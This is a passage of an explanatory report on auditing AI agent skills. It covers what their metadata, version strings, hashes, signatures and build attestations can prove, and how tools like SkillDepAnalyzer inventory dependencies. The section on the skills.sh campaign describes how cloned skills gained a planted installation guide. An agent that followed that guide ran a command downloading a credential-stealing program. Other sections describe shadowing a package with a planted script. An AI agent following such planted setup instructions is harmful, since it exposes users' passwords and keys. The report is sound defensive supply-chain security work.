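# Auditing agent skills: what version, dependency, compatibility and permission metadata can and cannot show

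## What an agent skill is and what its metadata says

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and data that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing a code change. Every skill has a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a block of named fields, called the front matter, followed by instructions in prose. The program that loads skills and runs the agent is called the client. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both clients. An agent that follows a skill works with the user's own access, so it can read files that the user can read and, where the client permits, run commands on the user's machine.

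Anthropic developed agent skills for its own products and made them an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, a blog post of 19 December, Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". A day later he added that OpenAI had put skills into the Codex documentation. By April 2026 the Agent Skills project's own list of compatible products, *Client Showcase*, had 33 entries, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot.

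Registries, the public catalogues where people find and install skills, have grown quickly. SkillsMP, which indexes public skill files on the code-hosting site GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, took a snapshot that day and were able to download 1,434,046 of them. The remaining eighth had dead links, had gone private or were unavailable for other reasons. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well skills work across tasks, counted 2,014,000 skills, up from about 37,000 in January 2026, with a peak of 33,692 new skills on 7 April. This total overstates the number of distinct skills because the researchers removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill that is both on GitHub and in a marketplace is counted twice. All of these figures count published skills and don't show how many are used.

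### How a client loads a skill

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, a folder with a valid SKILL.md is a complete skill. Authors may add a `scripts/` folder for code, `references/` for further documentation and `assets/` for templates and data files. They may also add anything else. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that the project made this explicit in August 2026. An auditor who looks only in the three named folders can therefore miss part of the skill.

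Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for people who build clients, describes three stages in which a client loads a skill. When a session starts, the client scans its skill folders and shows the model only each skill's name and description. This takes 50 to 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one, the unit in which a model reads text). When a skill looks relevant, the client passes on the full instructions, ideally fewer than 5,000 tokens. The agent uses scripts, reference documents and other files only when the instructions direct it to them.

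In most clients, the model decides which skill is relevant based only on each skill's name and description. Users can also call a skill by name, usually with a slash command. The description therefore serves both to document the skill for people and to help the model decide when to use it. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) notes that an incorrect or deliberately misleading description can steer this choice, because the component that chooses has not observed the skill running.

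The model may never see the rest of the front matter. Some clients let the model read SKILL.md as a raw file, including every field. Others have a dedicated tool for activating skills, and Agent Skills reports that most of these strip the front matter and pass on only the instructions. A line such as "Requires Python 3.14+" may then be seen only by people who read the file.

Most instruction files are short enough for a person to read. Among the software-engineering skills that *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) gathered from four marketplaces, 90 per cent had at most 4,150 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, though the longest had 37,499 tokens. But SKILL.md is a poor guide to what else is in the folder. Zhu and Wang examined 549 skills in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public repositories. Of these, 526 had files besides SKILL.md, but SKILL.md named all of those files by their full paths in only 21.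 This test is strict, since instructions can refer to a file loosely or to a whole folder. Even so, an auditor has to list the folder's contents directly, and that list won't include anything a script downloads when it runs.

Skills can also be stored outside a local folder. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how the open-source agent goose fetches skills from an MCP server, an outside service that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. As with a local skill, goose first reads a light catalogue of names and descriptions, then requests the full text of a skill when the model picks it. The text the auditor needs to examine is therefore on someone else's machine.

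### The six fields

In late October 2026 the specification defined six front-matter fields, two of them compulsory.

| Field | Status | What the author may enter |
| - | - | - |
| `name` | Required | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, identical to the folder's name |
| `description` | Required | Free text of up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | Optional | The name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder |
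| `compatibility` | Optional | Free text of up to 500 characters on what the skill needs around it |
| `metadata` | Optional | Any keys the author chooses, each with a text value |
| `allowed-tools` | Optional, experimental | Tools that the skill may use without asking the user first, separated by spaces |

The name field has the strictest rules, but they concern spelling. The specification has no way to reserve a name, so two unrelated people can each publish a `code-review`. The compatibility field can name a product ("Designed for Claude Code"), list required programs or state a need for internet access, all in ordinary sentences that a program would have to interpret. Agent Skills adds that most skills do not need this field, so its absence is weak evidence that a skill runs anywhere. It also warns that support for `allowed-tools` varies between clients. That field lists the tools a skill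 may use without asking permission, which is narrower than a list of everything the skill might access.

The specification has no dedicated fields for version and author, the two items an auditor would probably look for first. It shows them only as sample keys inside `metadata`, where a skill's author can use other names, such as `release` or `maintainer`, or omit the information. About a fifth of the skills that Jia and colleagues downloaded include a version.

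The skill format has no standard field for dependencies, meaning the other skills, software packages and outside services that a skill needs to work. Jia and colleagues found evidence of dependencies scattered across front matter, prose and code. Some skill authors invent a field such as `dependencies` or `requires`, but clients don't have to support it. Zhu and Wang found no `dependencies` field in any of their 549 skills, which they don't count as a fault because the format doesn't define one. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* recommends declaring packages inside each script and pinning each one to a particular version. The guide's Python example lists the package `beautifulsoup4` without a version, and the advice to pin comes a few lines later.

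Badhe and Tiwari's formal definition gives a sense of how much the format leaves to custom. Badhe and Tiwari write a skill as

S = (M, W, P, T, V)

where M is the metadata that describes what the skill can do, W the workflow, P the permissions the workflow needs, T the tools and services it calls, and V the skill's provenance and version information. (Provenance is the evidence of who made a skill, from what sources, and how it reached the user.) In a SKILL.md file, M has two required fields and W has the body, on which there are no format restrictions. P and T share one experimental field. V has whatever the author chose to put under `metadata`.

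The project's validation tool, `skills-ref`, checks that the front matter is well formed and that the name follows the rules, but a skill with a false description can still pass. Clients may be less strict than the tool. Agent Skills advises their developers to warn about a name that is too long or mismatched but load the skill anyway, and to refuse it only when the description is missing or the front matter is unreadable.

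The specification is hard to cite exactly because the published page has no version number or date. Gearscope's *Agent Skills Specification*, a review on a small website, also found no version tags, changelog or release process in the project's repository. A skill's author therefore cannot state which edition of the rules the skill follows. Zhu and Wang cited the exact state of the repository on the day they consulted it, 29 August 2026, and an auditor who needs a fixed text can do the same.

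### An invented example

The skill csv-report does not exist. It is an invented example, with nothing malicious in it, and it is meant to be unremarkable. Its front matter reads:

```yaml
---
name: csv-report
description: Summarises a CSV file as a short report with charts. Use when the user asks for a report on tabular data.
compatibility: Requires Python 3.12+
metadata:
  author: northfield-data
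  version: "1.2"
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)
---
```

The last line pre-approves reading files and running shell commands that begin with `python`. Below the front matter, the instructions have the agent install the Python package `pandas`, with no version number, run `scripts/report.py`, which uses `pandas`, and then call a second skill, `house-style`, to format the text. The instructions also link to a public web page for the meaning of unfamiliar column codes.

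The specification allows all of this. The front matter is valid and more informative than most, since it gives a version and an author, but it doesn't mention `pandas`, `house-style` or the web page.

### Four kinds of evidence and five questions

What an auditor can learn about csv-report comes in four kinds, and they differ in whom or what the auditor has to trust.

- An author's claim rests on the author's word. "Version 1.2" is a claim, and so is "Requires Python 3.12+", at least until somebody tries the skill on an older Python.
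- A checkable fact is something that another person can confirm without relying on the author. The folder contains `scripts/report.py`, for instance. Its content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, changes when any byte of them changes, so anyone with a trusted earlier hash can tell whether the copy is the same.
- An enforced limit is a restriction that a program applies whatever the instructions contain and whatever the model decides. A client that runs csv-report with the network switched off enforces one.
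- A record of what happened is a log of an actual run: which files the agent opened, which commands it ran, which addresses it contacted.

A claim can be false from the start or become outdated. Checkable facts are more reliable but can be irrelevant. For example, a matching hash confirms that a file hasn't changed, but the file may still be harmful. An enforced limit can allow too much or leave a path unguarded. A record covers only the run in which the client made it, and the next run may go differently.

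Zhu and Wang similarly distinguish four identities of a skill. Discovery identity is the metadata by which an agent finds the skill. Distribution identity covers the files, signatures and registry records that exist before a run. The resolved capability is everything that can take part in a given run, including downloaded packages and outside services. The effect is the resulting change in the outside world. They treat metadata written by a skill's author as untrusted input that cannot grant permission. Their main worry is that someone will confuse these levels by approving the folder and assuming the approval covers whatever the folder later fetches. This could happen with csv-report, without any edit to the skill, when the maintainers of `pandas` publish a new release.

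An audit of a skill has five questions to answer, and csv-report's front matter gets a different distance with each.

1. Who made it? The front matter has `northfield-data`, which anybody could have typed. It remains a claim until something outside the file, such as a signature, ties the skill to that publisher.
2. Is it unchanged since somebody reviewed it? The version number is no help by itself, because an author can alter the script and leave "1.2" in place. Comparing content hashes settles the matter for the files in the folder.
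3. What does it pull in? The front matter yields Python and nothing more. The package, the second skill and the web page come to light when someone reads the instructions and the script, and `pandas` and `house-style` may have dependencies of their own.
4. What may it do? Two kinds of tool use are pre-approved, but a Python program can read files, delete them and send them over the network. How much of that is possible in practice depends on the limits that the client or the operating system enforces.
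5. What did it do? The author wrote the front matter before the run took place, so no field in it could hold the answer. That takes a record made during the run, by the client or by the environment in which the skill ran.

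## Names, versions and signatures: is this the skill that was reviewed?

Suppose a security team reads every file in a skill called csv-report in March and approves it. In June a colleague installs a skill with the same name from a registry, and the team wants to know whether its approval still applies. It can compare the skill's name, its version string, the source repository commit it came from, and a content hash of the whole folder. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

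### Names

A matching name is weak evidence that two skills are the same. In Jia and colleagues' census of their June 2026 snapshot, 58.73 per cent of the 1,434,046 skills shared a name with at least one other skill. Of the shared names, 88.76 per cent occurred in more than one repository and 99.31 per cent belonged to skills with different content hashes.

Correcting a single comma changes a skill's hash, so the 99.31 per cent includes lightly edited copies as well as unrelated skills. The difference hardly matters to the security team, because in both cases a review of one skill doesn't cover the other.

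Descriptions are not much better as identifiers, since about a quarter of the skills shared theirs with another skill. In 11.57 per cent of cases, the name in the front matter differed from the folder's name, although the specification requires them to match. One tool may therefore list a skill under a name that another tool doesn't recognise.

### Version strings

A version string is the author's claim about which edition of the skill this is. In the same census, more than 99 per cent of skills had a name and a description, but only 20.12 per cent had a version string and 11.25 per cent named a licence. Jia and colleagues say the gap exists because the format is meant to help agents choose skills rather than to help people audit them.

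A curated library can close this gap. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 163 research skills that the company K-Dense maintains. Every skill has a version field, which automated checks cover. Kassis and colleagues still refuse to treat the version numbers as a sign of maturity. A version records what the author declares about compatibility, not how closely anyone reviewed the skill, and a revision that breaks nothing can still rewrite much of the text. One skill, on validating laboratory methods, also has a `last-reviewed` date of 27 July 2026. That is more useful to an auditor than "1.0", but it is still a claim, and the field doesn't name the reviewer or describe what the review covered.

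Depth of review probably varies within the library. K-Dense warns in its security guidance that community contributions may receive less review than the skills its staff write. K-Dense is listed as the author of 131 skills, and outside contributors, under 17 names, are listed for 24. Another four skills come from a different public repository, and four list no author. An auditor could use the author field to decide which skills to read first, provided that the program collecting the data checks both field names, since the library uses `skill-author` and csv-report uses `author`.

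The library also has its own version number, which changes independently of those of individual skills. Its most recent 100 releases span 311 days, or nearly ten a month, so Kassis and colleagues ask researchers who publish a result to cite the library's release as well as the skill's name and version.

### Source commits

A release of that kind can be traced to a commit. Git, the version-control system GitHub is built on, stores a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the entire repository. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so changing the files changes the identifier. A tag, such as `v2.65.0`, is a readable label for a commit. A repository's owner can normally move a tag to a different commit, so a tag is weaker evidence than a commit identifier.

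GitHub (2026) announced `gh skill` in April, a command-line tool that installs skills and can pin them to a tag or a commit. When publishers release a skill with the tool, they can choose to make the release immutable, so that even the repository's administrators can't alter it. An auditor who relies on a tag should check whether the publisher chose this.

A commit shows which snapshot of which repository a skill came from, but not whether the copy on the user's disk still matches that snapshot. It is of little use once the repository has disappeared. A new commit can also be a false alarm, because an edit anywhere in the repository produces one even when the skill's folder hasn't changed.

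### Content hashes

A hash of the folder avoids the false alarms. The program first hashes each file, then makes a list of file names and hashes, and finally hashes the list:

hash(folder) = H(name₁, H(file₁), name₂, H(file₂), …, nameₙ, H(fileₙ))

where H is the hash function. If one byte of `scripts/report.py` changes, so does that file's hash, and with it the hash of the list. Adding, deleting or renaming a file has the same effect. Git already computes such a value for every folder and calls it a tree hash.

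Say that in May the author of csv-report changes one sentence of the instructions, so that the agent not only looks up column codes on the public web page but also submits three sample rows to it for a better match. The author means well and doesn't think of it as a new version. The security team now compares its notes from March with the June copy (the identifiers here are as invented as the skill):

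| Identifier | March | June | Match? |
| - | - | - | - |
| Name | csv-report | csv-report | Yes |
| Version | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Source commit | 4be19c… | a07d52… | No |
| Folder hash | 91f3e0… | c6624b… | No |

The skill has the same name and version as the approved one, but it now sends part of the user's data to an outside website. The changed hash shows that something in the folder is different, but not what, and correcting a spelling mistake would also have changed it. To find the difference, the team has to compare the two texts, so it should have kept the March copy along with the hash.

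Existing tools use folder hashes mainly to find updates, rather than to check that an installed skill is the one that was reviewed. When `gh skill` installs a skill, it writes the source folder's tree hash into the front matter of the installed SKILL.md. According to *gh-skill-update*, GitHub's manual page for the update command, the tool later compares this hash with the remote repository to see whether the publisher has changed the skill. The recorded hash stays the same if someone edits `report.py` on the user's machine, so an auditor has to compute a new hash from the local files. Even then, the result won't match the publisher's hash, because `gh skill` added a line to SKILL.md during installation.

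Users can force the tool to download a skill again. This restores modified files but, according to GitHub's *gh skill update*, leaves extra local files in place, so a planted script would remain.

Vercel's `skills` command-line tool for its registry, skills.sh, keeps its hashes in a separate lock file. According to Mintlify's *lock files*, a documentation page for the tool, the hash changes whenever any file in the skill's folder changes. The tool then reports the difference as an available update, according to Mintlify's *update system*. Some skills have no hash, including those from Git hosts other than GitHub and those installed under older lock files, according to Mintlify. Vercel's lock file also stores no branch, tag or commit, according to a competing installer's documentation on pkg.go.dev. If that is right, a user can tell that a skill has changed but can't use the lock file to get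 the earlier text back.

### How copies lose their origin

People often get a skill by copying its folder from one repository into another. This doesn't copy the Git history, so the skill's history in the new repository begins with whoever made the copy. Jia and colleagues cite a discussion in which Claude Code users complained that marketplaces distribute skills as copied snapshots, and that a skill's original repository, path and version information are lost on submission.

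A copy of csv-report would still have `northfield-data` in its author field. Its folder hash would match the original's, so an auditor who already suspected a connection could confirm that the two are identical, but not who copied whom. If the copier made a single edit, the hashes would no longer match, and a correction from northfield-data would have no way to reach the people using the copy.

Warnings about a skill can also fail to cover its copies. Researchers had reported `clawhub1` as malicious under one account, and Jia and colleagues found copies of it in a different account's repository, where a blocklist of publishers would have missed them.

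GitHub presents its front-matter record as a remedy because the source and hash stay in the folder when someone copies it into another project. The record helps honest users track updates, but it is weak evidence if the copier may be dishonest, since they can edit those lines as easily as the rest of the file.

### Signing a skill

A digital signature ties a set of files to the holder of a secret key, and it stays valid when the files are copied. The publisher hashes the files in the folder, signs the list of hashes with the secret key and publishes the signature with the skill. A user hashes the files again and checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key comes in a certificate, which the user traces back to a root certificate they already trust. The check fails if a signed file has changed or somebody else made the signature.

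NVIDIA signs the skills in its public catalogue and has described this as an experiment. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how to check the signatures. Each signature is a file called `skill.oms.sig` at the top level of the skill's folder. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which extends a scheme for signing single files to whole directory trees. By default, the signature covers everything in the folder except itself. To verify a skill, the user needs the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's root certificate.

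When it announced the scheme, NVIDIA contrasted it with registries that can identify who uploaded a skill but give users no way to check the file they downloaded. Being able to check the file is a real advantage, though two details of the procedure affect how useful it is.

NVIDIA's instructions have users download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who controlled that repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. A user who had obtained the certificate earlier, or through another channel, would notice the replacement.

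The other is how verification treats extra files. Strict verification fails if the folder contains a file that wasn't there at signing, and NVIDIA recommends the strict check for production releases. Yet the sample commands in its announcement include `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which permits additions. When Python runs a script, it looks for modules in the script's own folder first. If someone added a file named `pandas.py` to the `scripts/` folder in csv-report, `report.py` would load it instead of the real pandas library, and every signed file would still be intact.

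The strict check may conflict with `gh skill`, which writes its own record into SKILL.md. This changes a signed file, so a signed skill installed that way would presumably fail verification until somebody restored the original. An old copy, however, still passes after NVIDIA has published a corrected version, because the check's three inputs include no information about later releases.

None of this shows whether the instructions are safe to follow. NVIDIA states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* places signing near the end of a longer process. NVIDIA first scans the skill for risky behaviour and tests whether it improves an agent's work. The author then completes a skill card, a document on the skill's purpose, owner, licence and known risks, before NVIDIA signs the folder.

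A valid NVIDIA signature is therefore indirect evidence that these steps took place, and its value depends on how well NVIDIA carried them out. A team can release a skill with a high-risk finding if it records why it accepted the finding. The security scan also skips some parts of the folder that the signature covers, such as the evaluation files. The signature shows that nobody has altered the skill card since signing, but it doesn't show that the card is accurate. If northfield-data had signed the May version of csv-report, the signature would verify, and the skill would still send sample rows to a website.

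### Build attestations and public logs

A build attestation records how a folder was produced, which a signature on the folder doesn't show. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework, says the attestation should contain the hash of the finished product, the service that built it, and the inputs, including the source repository and commit. Attestations at higher SLSA levels are harder to forge. At level 1, the publisher may write the attestation without signing it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build so that the people who run the build can't tamper with the result.

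For csv-report, a build service would fetch the repository at a given commit, package the skill's folder, hash the package and sign a statement linking the hash to the commit. Someone who later found the package in an unrelated collection could trace it to northfield-data's repository without relying on the front matter.

Most skills consist of text and short scripts, which need no building, so an auditor can compare them with the source directly. An attestation is more useful when the folder contains a compiled program, because a reader can't easily tell which source code produced it.

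Sigstore, an open-source signing project, addresses a different weakness, the long-lived secret key that a thief could use for years. A publisher or an automated build proves its identity to Sigstore, for example through a GitHub account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that names this identity and expires after about ten minutes. The publisher uses the certificate to sign, and Sigstore records the signature in a public, append-only log. Anyone who monitors the log can detect an attempt to delete or rewrite an entry.

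The person verifying a skill would then check that the certificate names the expected publisher and that the log entry dates from those ten minutes. Publishers can also search the log for signatures made in their name that they don't recognise. But the log accepts entries from anyone, including malicious publishers, whose signatures are just as valid.

The skill format has no field for signatures or attestations. A client that follows the specification can load an unsigned skill without a warning, so verification is left to users, installers and organisations that add their own checks.

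### The skills.sh campaign

An attack in the summer of 2026 tested most of these identifiers. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how someone cloned genuine skills, waited for the clones to attract users on skills.sh, and then made the clones harmful. Zenity sells security products for agents, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out, so it benefits from alarm about skills. However, its report gives dates, commit identifiers and file hashes.

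The developers of an AI tool called Paperclip publish their code on GitHub under the name `paperclipai`. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name, `getpaperclipai`, and cloned the whole Paperclip repository, including its skills. By 5 July the cloned skills had their first recorded installs, and their files were still identical to the genuine ones. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the software in the repository but did not change the skills.

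The attacker changed the skills on 11 July by adding the same installation guide to seven places in the repository, including the folders of several skills. The guide presented a command as the normal setup procedure. The command downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The program collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read only SKILL.md could have missed the command.

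By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this group of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not separate users. The total is the sum of the counters for several related skills, and the number of victims is unknown. On 11 July, the registry's list of trending skills had shown about 46,600 installs for six of them, so most of the total probably came after the harmful change. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies stayed on users' machines until the users deleted them.

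A team that compared folder hashes on 5 July would have correctly found that the files matched the genuine, harmless Paperclip skills, but the hashes could not show that a different person now controlled the next update. If the genuine project had signed its skills, those signatures would have survived the cloning and also verified on 5 July. After 11 July, the altered skills would have failed a strict check against that project's certificate. A check that accepted any valid signature would not have helped, because the attacker could have signed the altered skills with their own key.

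Another part of the campaign shows a limit of build records. The attacker published a software package, `paperclip-ai`, whose public source code looked harmless. The automated release workflow fetched a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand, rather than building the public code, and published it to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, using the workflow's verified identity. An attestation that named the repository and the workflow would have been accurate. To discover the deception, an auditor would have had to read the workflow and see where the file came from.

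Pinning would have protected only users who installed a cloned skill between 5 and 11 July and pinned it to that day's commit. `gh skill` skips pinned skills when it updates, so these users would have kept the harmless files. Users without a pin would have seen the altered folder as an available update. Pinning to a tag would have been less secure, because the attacker owned the repository and could have moved the tag before a colleague installed the skill from it.

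Anyone who first installed a skill after 11 July would have pinned the harmful version. A pin also would not have locked the program that the guide downloaded, since the attacker could replace it on the server at any time without changing the skill's folder. Pinning also stops users of legitimate skills from receiving corrections until they decide to update. Kassis and colleagues say of their own library that a pin records which instructions were available, and that those instructions may be wrong or out of date.

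## Dependencies: what a skill brings with it

Pinning csv-report to a commit fixes the version of the files in its folder. csv-report also uses `pandas`, the `house-style` skill and a web page of column codes, which are outside the folder and unaffected by the pin. A security team that has approved every file in the folder therefore still hasn't seen everything the skill relies on.

A skill's dependencies can be other skills, software packages, or outside services such as MCP servers and web APIs. Packages usually come from a public index such as PyPI or npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. In their June 2026 snapshot, Jia and colleagues found the following direct dependencies:

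| The skill depends directly on | Skills | Share of all skills |
| - | - | - |
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

Only 1.40 per cent of the skills had a front-matter field that could list their dependencies, so an auditor nearly always has to search the instructions and scripts for them.

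### Why ordinary inventory tools miss them

Many software companies keep a software bill of materials, or SBOM, for their programs. This is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and sources. When somebody discovers a flaw in a package, the company can search its SBOMs for every program that includes it.

The tools that produce SBOMs mostly read manifests, which are files in a fixed format where a developer lists the packages a program needs. A Python project often has one called `requirements.txt`. csv-report has no manifest, so a tool that looks for one would find nothing to read. The instruction to install `pandas` is an ordinary sentence in SKILL.md, and the only other trace of the dependency is an import line in `report.py`.

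Dependencies are hard to identify from a skill's prose because skills also mention packages in examples and troubleshooting tips. A tool has to distinguish a requirement like "Install pandas" from a mention like "this also works on data exported from pandas." Even a tool that did this correctly would have trouble recording the result, since existing SBOM formats have no component type for a skill and no way to express that one skill reuses another.

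### How SkillDepAnalyzer builds an inventory

Jia and colleagues wrote SkillDepAnalyzer, a program that reads a skill and produces a skill bill of materials, which is a single inventory of skills, packages and services. The program works in five steps.

The program first parses SKILL.md, separating the front matter from the body. The front matter is structured, so the program can read the name, version and description directly. It takes these from the body only when the front matter is missing or incomplete.

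It then gathers candidate dependencies from entries in a `requires` field, installation commands, links to other skills, and mentions in the text. For csv-report, these would include `pandas` and `house-style`. The web page may not count, because SkillDepAnalyzer looks for MCP servers, API endpoints and webhooks (addresses where one program receives messages from another), and this is a plain link to a page of definitions.

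In the third step, the program weighs the evidence for each candidate. An installation command or a manifest entry is enough to establish a package dependency. If the text only mentions a package, the program checks whether a package of exactly that name exists in the public index and whether the surrounding words suggest a requirement. It records candidates that fail these checks in the inventory as annotations, which an auditor can read but which don't count as dependencies.

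Skills need more care because so many share a name, so SkillDepAnalyzer looks for a repository or a file path as well as the name. csv-report refers to `house-style` by name alone, so SkillDepAnalyzer would search the installed skills and then its own collection. It ranks the matches by name, repository, path, owner and number of GitHub stars, in that order, and accepts the best one if it scores above a threshold. Several unrelated skills are called `house-style`, so it could pick the wrong one.

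Next it resolves each dependency recursively. For a package, it looks up the package's dependencies, preferably on the local machine, where the installed versions are known, and otherwise in the public index. For a skill, it repeats the whole procedure on that skill's SKILL.md. It keeps a list of visited skills so that two skills that refer to each other don't cause an infinite loop. It does not expand services, because it can't inspect what they run on.

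Finally, it removes duplicates, checks the result against a schema and writes the skill bill of materials. A company can convert the file to SPDX or CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, and load it into tools it already has. This inventory lists what a skill could bring in, whereas *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate inventory for each run, listing the skills that took part.

### How accurate the inventory is

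Jia and colleagues tested the program on 500 skills in which two researchers had independently marked every dependency. The researchers agreed on 1,581 and settled 11 disputed cases by discussion. This left 1,586 dependencies, of which 708 were on skills, 442 on services and 436 on packages.

Two measures matter here. Precision, P, is the share of reported dependencies that are real. Recall, R, is the share of real dependencies that the tool reports. The F1 score combines them:

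F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool can't get a high score by reporting only the few dependencies it can identify reliably. Microsoft's SBOM generator, `sbom-tool`, had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.15. Its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.24, while the plain average is 0.375.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1, all dependencies | F1, packages only |
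| - | - | - | - | - |
| SkillDepAnalyzer | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ScanCode | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

ScanCode had the best overall score of the five ordinary SBOM tools in the test, at 0.25 against SkillDepAnalyzer's 0.95. The gap is partly due to scope, because the ordinary tools aren't designed to detect skills or services. A tool that identified every package without error would find only 436 of the 1,586 dependencies and score 0.43. The package-only scores are a fairer comparison, and the best ordinary tool scored 0.58 there against SkillDepAnalyzer's 0.93. Most of the ordinary tools' failure therefore comes from their scope, but they also do badly at finding packages in skills.

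The language model tended to report things merely related to a skill's subject, and it missed skills that the instructions referred to only by path. Jia and colleagues tried one model with one fixed prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how well a better prompt or a stronger model could do.

They also tested whole dependency graphs, using 100 skills with dependency chains three to five levels deep. SkillDepAnalyzer again had an F1 of 0.95, and none of the other tools could do this at all.

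Results are likely to be somewhat worse outside the benchmark, for two reasons. First, the 500 benchmark skills were chosen so that all three kinds of dependency were well represented, but most published skills have no detected dependency, so the program has more chances to report one that isn't there. Second, about one in nine of the package dependencies it reported was wrong (a precision of 0.89), and a wrong link near the top of a dependency graph also brings in everything below it.

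### What skills inherit from each other

For most skills, tracing indirect dependencies adds few to the total. Jia and colleagues found a median ratio of indirect to direct dependencies of 0.5. At that ratio, a skill with two direct dependencies has one indirect dependency. The ratio rises to 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th.

A skill called `windows-95-web-designer` is an extreme case. It names three other skills and no packages, but when SkillDepAnalyzer followed those skills and their dependencies in turn, it found 1,938 components, of which 1,754 were packages. The researchers inspected this and similar skills by hand and found that many of them coordinate a workflow by handing each job to another skill, which has its own dependencies.

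A single run would probably install far fewer than 1,754 packages, because the researchers also counted optional dependencies. But someone who reads only this skill's SKILL.md sees three names and can't tell which packages a run will install, or whether it will install any.

Skills inherit most of their packages this way. If each skill that carries a given package counts as one exposure, skills inherited 71.87 per cent of npm exposures and 73.33 per cent of PyPI exposures from other skills. The npm package `rimraf`, which deletes files and folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 have it only because a skill they reuse needs it.

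Dependencies between skills can also be circular. According to Jia and colleagues, 30.41 per cent of skills with dependencies have at least one cycle in their dependency graph. This percentage is presumably of skills that depend on other skills, because 30.41 per cent of all 524,802 skills with dependencies would be more than the 127,891 that depend on another skill. One suite has 140 skills about storing and transferring bitcoin, all linked by mutual references. Approving one skill in such a group means little unless the auditor reads the others, and removing a harmful one may mean changing every skill that refers to it.

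Auditing is easier in one respect because reuse is concentrated in a few skills. In a collection of 1.43 million skills, the 20 most reused receive 14.12 per cent of all links between skills, so a careful review of those 20 would benefit many users. A harmful change to any one of them would also reach many users.

### Warning signs below the surface

Jia and colleagues searched the skills for six families of suspicious text patterns, such as commands that download a program and immediately run it. They then counted the skills that contained a match or reached one through a dependency.

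Between 60 and 78 per cent of the affected skills, depending on the pattern family, had a match only in their dependencies. For download-and-run commands, this was true of 3,888 of the 6,097 affected skills, so an auditor who searched only each skill's own text would have missed those 3,888.

A match doesn't show that a skill is harmful, because legitimate installation guides often include instructions to download and run a script, and the pattern can't distinguish these from an attack. Jia and colleagues call the matches "audit signals" and confirmed only selected cases by hand. The percentages also depend on how often other skills reuse a flagged skill. A skill for managing GitHub repositories triggered two of the patterns, and 44 of the 47 skills that reached that skill did so only through a dependency, so one ambiguous text accounts for 44 entries in the count.

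The result is quite different for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. Of the 194 affected skills in this group, only 26 (13.40 per cent) were affected through dependencies alone, so most could be found without following any links. The group is small and contains only attacks that somebody had already noticed.

The figures for packages show the opposite. Attackers have tampered with releases of `axios`, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. Of the 3,413 skills that carry it, 3,345 inherit it from a dependency. These skills don't necessarily carry a tampered release, but many of the inherited instructions install `axios` without naming a version, so the user gets whichever version the package index offers that day.

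Services were the rarest route. Only 29 skills reached an MCP server with a published vulnerability or a record of malicious behavior, and 27 of those did so indirectly. A skill called `aegis-research-lab` still referenced one such server, `postmark-mcp`, after the security company Snyk had documented it as malicious. Other skills in the same repository depend on `aegis-research-lab`, so they reach the server without referencing it themselves.

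### The graph of csv-report

csv-report has three links leading out of it. The first goes to `pandas`, which needs the packages `numpy` and `python-dateutil`. The latter needs a small package called `six`.

The second link goes to `house-style`. Suppose this skill tells the agent to tidy the text with `prettier`, a JavaScript formatting program from npm, and to call `csv-report` whenever a document contains a table of figures. The two skills now form a cycle, and a user who installed `csv-report` to summarise data has also acquired `prettier`.

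The third link goes to the web page of column codes, and there the graph ends. Whatever produces the page is out of sight.

That makes seven components besides csv-report. The graph doesn't show what passes along each link, so the inventory would stay the same after the author's May edit, which had the agent send sample rows to the web page.

### Pinning packages

An inventory of names leaves open which release of each package the user will get. There are several ways to ask for `pandas`, from the loosest to the strictest:

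```text
pandas
pandas>=2.2
pandas==2.2.3
pandas==2.2.3 --hash=sha256:…
```

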